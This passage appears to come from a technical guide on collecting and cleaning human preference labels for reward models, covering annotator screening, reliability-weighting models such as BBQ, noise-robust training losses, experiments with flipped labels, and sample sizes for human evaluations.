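Screening annotators can matter more than any later correction. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) had two groups compare images from 28 compression programs. One group of 50 had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and had practised on pairs with a known better image. The other 62 people had not met this standard. Each group gave about 2,000 answers. They resampled the annotators thousands of times and fitted a standard Bradley–Terry model to each resample. The model picked the top program in the official ranking 98.9% of the time with the screened group and 23.6% with the other. Because the screened group had also practised, the separate effects of screening and practice are unknown.

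For most projects, ten of the easy pairs described in the previous section are enough for an entry test. With a pass mark of eight, someone who is right on 95% of easy pairs passes 99% of the time, while someone guessing passes 5% of the time. The test also catches people who always click the left image, as long as the better image appears on a random side.

Removing people because they disagree with others is riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common reliability scores on safety ratings by 123 people and survey answers from 207 crowd workers. Separate quality checks had already identified the spammers in both groups. The scores often picked out people with unusual opinions instead of spammers. On the safety ratings, two of the scores helped slightly when used to remove only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey,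 no cut-off classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers, not random ones. The paper recommends removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on such scores, although spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups.

Annotator training should target the disagreements that better instructions can settle. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which a project should fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences, which it should record. A few trial tasks help tell the two apart. For example, a clearer rule will help if two people disagree about a harbour scene because one penalised an extra finger and the other ignored it. But if both followed the rule and one finds the image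 sadder, more training would only teach them to give the same answer.

Khetan and colleagues note that paying per answer encourages people to put speed ahead of accuracy. Hourly pay removes that incentive, and a bonus for correct answers on hidden pairs with known answers gives people a reason to stay alert. A bonus for agreeing with the majority is a bad idea for questions of taste, because it pays people to guess what others will choose.

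### Estimating each person's reliability

Instead of removing annotators, a statistical model can give each of them a weight. Aczel and colleagues presented such a model, BBQ, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model, a reliability q between 0 and 1. With probability q the person judges as Bradley–Terry assumes, and otherwise they flip a coin:

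P(this person picks A over B) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × ½.

An annotator who guesses on a share 1 − q of pairs gets half of those wrong, so their flip rate e is (1 − q)/2, and q equals the factor 1 − 2e above. A flip rate of 16% corresponds to a q of 0.68. On a close pair, about 11 answers from an annotator with a q of 0.3 provide as much information as one error-free answer.

The program doesn't know the scores or the reliabilities in advance, so it estimates them in turns:

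1. It starts with provisional scores and a provisional q for each person.
2. For every answer, it calculates the chance that the person was judging and not guessing. Suppose the current scores give A a 90% chance of beating B. If someone with a q of 0.8 picks A, that chance is 88%, and if they pick B, it is 44%. For someone with a q of 0.3, the figures are 44% and 8%.
3. It sets each person's q to the average of these chances over all their answers. In the main experiments, it also adds ten imaginary answers, nine of them informed, so that a few odd choices don't ruin a newcomer's score.
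4. It recalculates the samples' scores, counting each answer in proportion to its chance of being informed.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the scores almost stop changing.

No round can make the overall fit worse, although the process may settle on a solution that is not the best. The table shows how often three methods picked the right compression program. Crowd-BT is an older model that also estimates reliability.

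| Annotators | Answers | Standard Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 2,012 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 2,062 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Everyone | 4,074 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ limits the damage from poor annotators. But the screened group alone did as well as all the annotators together, so the 2,062 unscreened answers added nothing for this purpose, even with BBQ. A project that can screen annotators in advance should do that first.

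The evidence for BBQ is also weaker than the table suggests. Both methods begin by assuming how far apart the scores are likely to be. When the researchers made that assumption much stronger for the standard model, its success rate with everyone's answers rose from 77% to 99.5%, though its overall ranking became slightly less accurate. BBQ gave the most accurate overall ranking on five of the eight datasets, usually by a small margin. The paper describes it as second on the other three, but in the paper's own results it came third on the screened group. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of ranking and paid for the study.

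BBQ needs several people who each make many comparisons among the same samples, but training data for a language model often has only one answer per pair. With one label per item, the usual methods estimate that every annotator is perfect, because no two annotators label the same item and so none can disagree. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on all the labels and check how often each person agrees with its predictions. They then retrain the model, giving more weight to people who agree more often. They tested this on image labels, but a reward model's predictions could be used the same way for comparisons.

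### How a reliability model can silence a minority

All these models treat disagreement with the consensus as a sign of guessing. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer detailed illustrations and 20% always prefer simple ones. The first scores favour detail, so the models treat the minority's answers as likely guesses and give them less weight, which makes the scores favour detail even more. Once BBQ gives the detailed image a 95% chance of being preferred, someone in the minority with 40 answers gets a q of about 0.2, and each of their answers counts for about 2% of an informed one. The final scores will suggest that almost everyone prefers detail, although only 80% of the annotators do.

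*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to prevent this with a model that lets groups of annotators have different right answers. Its estimates of individual competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, and were about as good for the minority as for the majority. The model works less well when too few members of the minority judge an item. As the share of spam rose from 0% to 25%, its accuracy on the minority's answers fell by about 4% on average.

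A simpler check is to look at everyone with a low reliability score before using the weights. Someone who passes the easy pairs and gives the same answers a week later is probably paying attention but has different taste. Their answers should keep their full weight or be used to train a separate set of scores.

### Losses that allow for wrong answers

Some wrong answers will remain, and a team can change the training loss to allow for them. Let L(A, B) = −log p be the ordinary loss when the annotator chose A over B, where p is the probability the model currently gives to that choice. The loss for the reverse answer is L(B, A) = −log(1 − p). The last three columns show how hard one training step pushes the model towards the recorded answer when e is 16%.

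| Loss | Formula | Push if p = 90% | Push if p = 50% | Push if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L(A, B) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed | (1 − e)·L(A, B) + e·L(B, A) | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Corrected | [(1 − e)·L(A, B) − e·L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e) | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Flip-aware | −log[(1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p)] | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The smoothed loss treats every answer as 84% certain. For each answer, the loss is lowest when p is 84%, so one answer can't make the model extremely confident. The drawback is that smoothing further weakens preferences that accidental answers have already weakened in the data. If everyone prefers A and 16% of answers are flipped by accident, the recorded split is 84:16, and smoothing trains the model towards 73:27.

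The corrected loss undoes the dilution. With e at 16%, it multiplies the loss for the recorded answer by 1.24 and subtracts 0.24 times the loss for the reverse answer. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean data. But the push toward the recorded answer never falls below 0.24, however confident the model is. A large network that sees each pair only once or twice could keep widening the gap on a wrong answer indefinitely. Khetan and colleagues also warn that the weights in this kind of loss become unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%.

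The flip-aware loss uses the same formula as BBQ, with the flip rate in place of q. It changes the model less when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the annotator's answer, because the answer is then more likely to be a mistake. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between their scores. They start with ordinary training, since networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, and then alternate between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. If a pair's estimated flip rate goes above 50%, training moves the model towards the response the annotator rejected.

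The flip rates depend partly on the model's own scores, so the method can treat a sincere but unusual preference as an error and may train against it.

A team that knows who gave each answer can use each person's own flip rate. Khetan and colleagues weight each possible answer by its probability of being right, given the votes and each voter's reliability. For a single comparison, this is the smoothed loss with a personal flip rate. With three annotators who are each 84% accurate, a 2:1 vote would count as 84% certain and a unanimous one as 99%. Khetan and colleagues report that their method worked much better than the corrected loss on image labels.

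Filtering goes further and leaves doubtful answers out. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM works on scores for single responses. It matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions for responses with similar meaning, but only has to match a set share of the data, such as 80%. It mainly leaves out responses whose labels conflict with the predictions for similar ones. The team has to choose the share, and if it is lower than the true share of correct labels, the filter will also remove correct labels on unusual responses.

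### What happens when researchers add errors

Researchers usually test these losses by flipping some labels on purpose. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the preferences flipped, to train a small language model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, supplied the preferences and scored the finished reviews from 0 to 1.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
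|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss recovered nearly all of the lost quality. Smoothing helped the reward model but made DPO worse. The test suits the corrected loss very well, because the flips were random and the researchers had removed pairs without a clear winner. The differences were smaller on the human preferences in HH-RLHF. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

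*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the reward model itself, also on HH-RLHF, with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped. With 10% swapped, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and one of the models stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. But the gap between the scores of winners and losers shrank steadily. The theory predicts this, because random flips below 50% don't change which answer is more common, and HH-RLHF is large enough for the order to remain detectable. Even with 30% extra flips, its 160,800 pairs carry as much information as about 26,000 pairs without those flips.

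The smaller gaps still affect the generator. With 30% of answers flipped, a true 70:30 preference looks like 58:42, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.32. This has the same effect as raising β by a factor of 2.6, so lowering β would compensate if every gap shrank in the same proportion. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not reliably reveal noisy labels, and a team should also check the score gaps and test the generator.

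Noisy labels can also lead a reward model to rely on shortcuts such as response length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were swapped, although the two figures may be different kinds of correlation. Swapping half the labels leaves pure noise, but the reward model trained on them still ranked responses partly by length.

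Random flips imitate human error poorly, but they are still the standard test. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses rates of 20% and 40%. Xu and colleagues object that the chance of a mistake depends on what people are judging. Long responses tire them, and confusing ones are easy to misread. People also make many of their mistakes on near-ties, where a wrong answer does little harm, so a random flip rate of 20% may do more harm than a human error rate of 20%.

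A correction designed for random flips can also make a shared bias worse. Suppose 16% of answers are wrong because everyone picked the longer response on those pairs. The corrected loss would push the model towards these wrong answers harder than ordinary training does, since it relies on correct answers on similar pairs to outweigh them. The flip-aware loss could help only if the model had already learned from the other pairs that length doesn't matter.

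For most projects, ordinary training on well-collected data is a reasonable starting point. If the agreement rate suggests a flip rate above about 10%, smoothing is worth trying for a reward model, and the corrected loss for DPO. The test set should be a few hundred pairs, each judged by several careful people, because the method that best fits the noisy labels may have learned the annotators' mistakes.

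### How many answers a pilot needs

Comparing two training methods takes more answers than many teams collect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the usual formula for testing whether people prefer one model to another:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84, and for 90% power it is 1.28. To detect a 55:45 preference with 80% power, a team needs (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²), or about 785 answers.

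| Recorded preference | Answers for 80% power | Answers for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52:48 | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55:45 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60:40 | 197 | 263 |
| 70:30 | 50 | 66 |

These figures count only decisive answers. If people call 20% of pairs a tie, collecting 785 decisive answers takes about 980 judgements. The figures also depend on the split in the recorded answers, after any flips. If the true preference is 55:45 and 16% of answers are flipped, the recorded split is 53.4:46.6, and the number of decisive answers needed rises to about 1,700.

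Small differences between models are common. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and six were within ten points of an even split. The same was true of 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of those between code generators. The typical pair among those six Chatbot Arena pairs would need about 500 votes to detect the difference with 90% power. A test with 100 answers that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

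Lee argues that a fixed set of well-chosen prompts makes differences easier to detect, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. Results did vary less on MT-Bench, a test with fixed prompts, than on Chatbot Arena. But the typical gap between models was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench, so detecting it did not take fewer answers.

Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive answers to estimate the win rate before planning the full test. A pilot of that size can detect a large difference but is too small to plan a test for a small one. If A wins 56% of 50 comparisons, the formula gives a requirement of about 730 answers at 90% power. But the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the real requirement could be 66 answers or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter, such as 55:45, and use the pilot to measure the tie rate,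 the time per answer and the agreement between annotators.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if many people judge the same few prompts. With ten answers on each prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, a team would need 2.8 times as many answers, or about 2,200 instead of 785. Collecting one answer on each of 785 prompts would avoid most of that increase.
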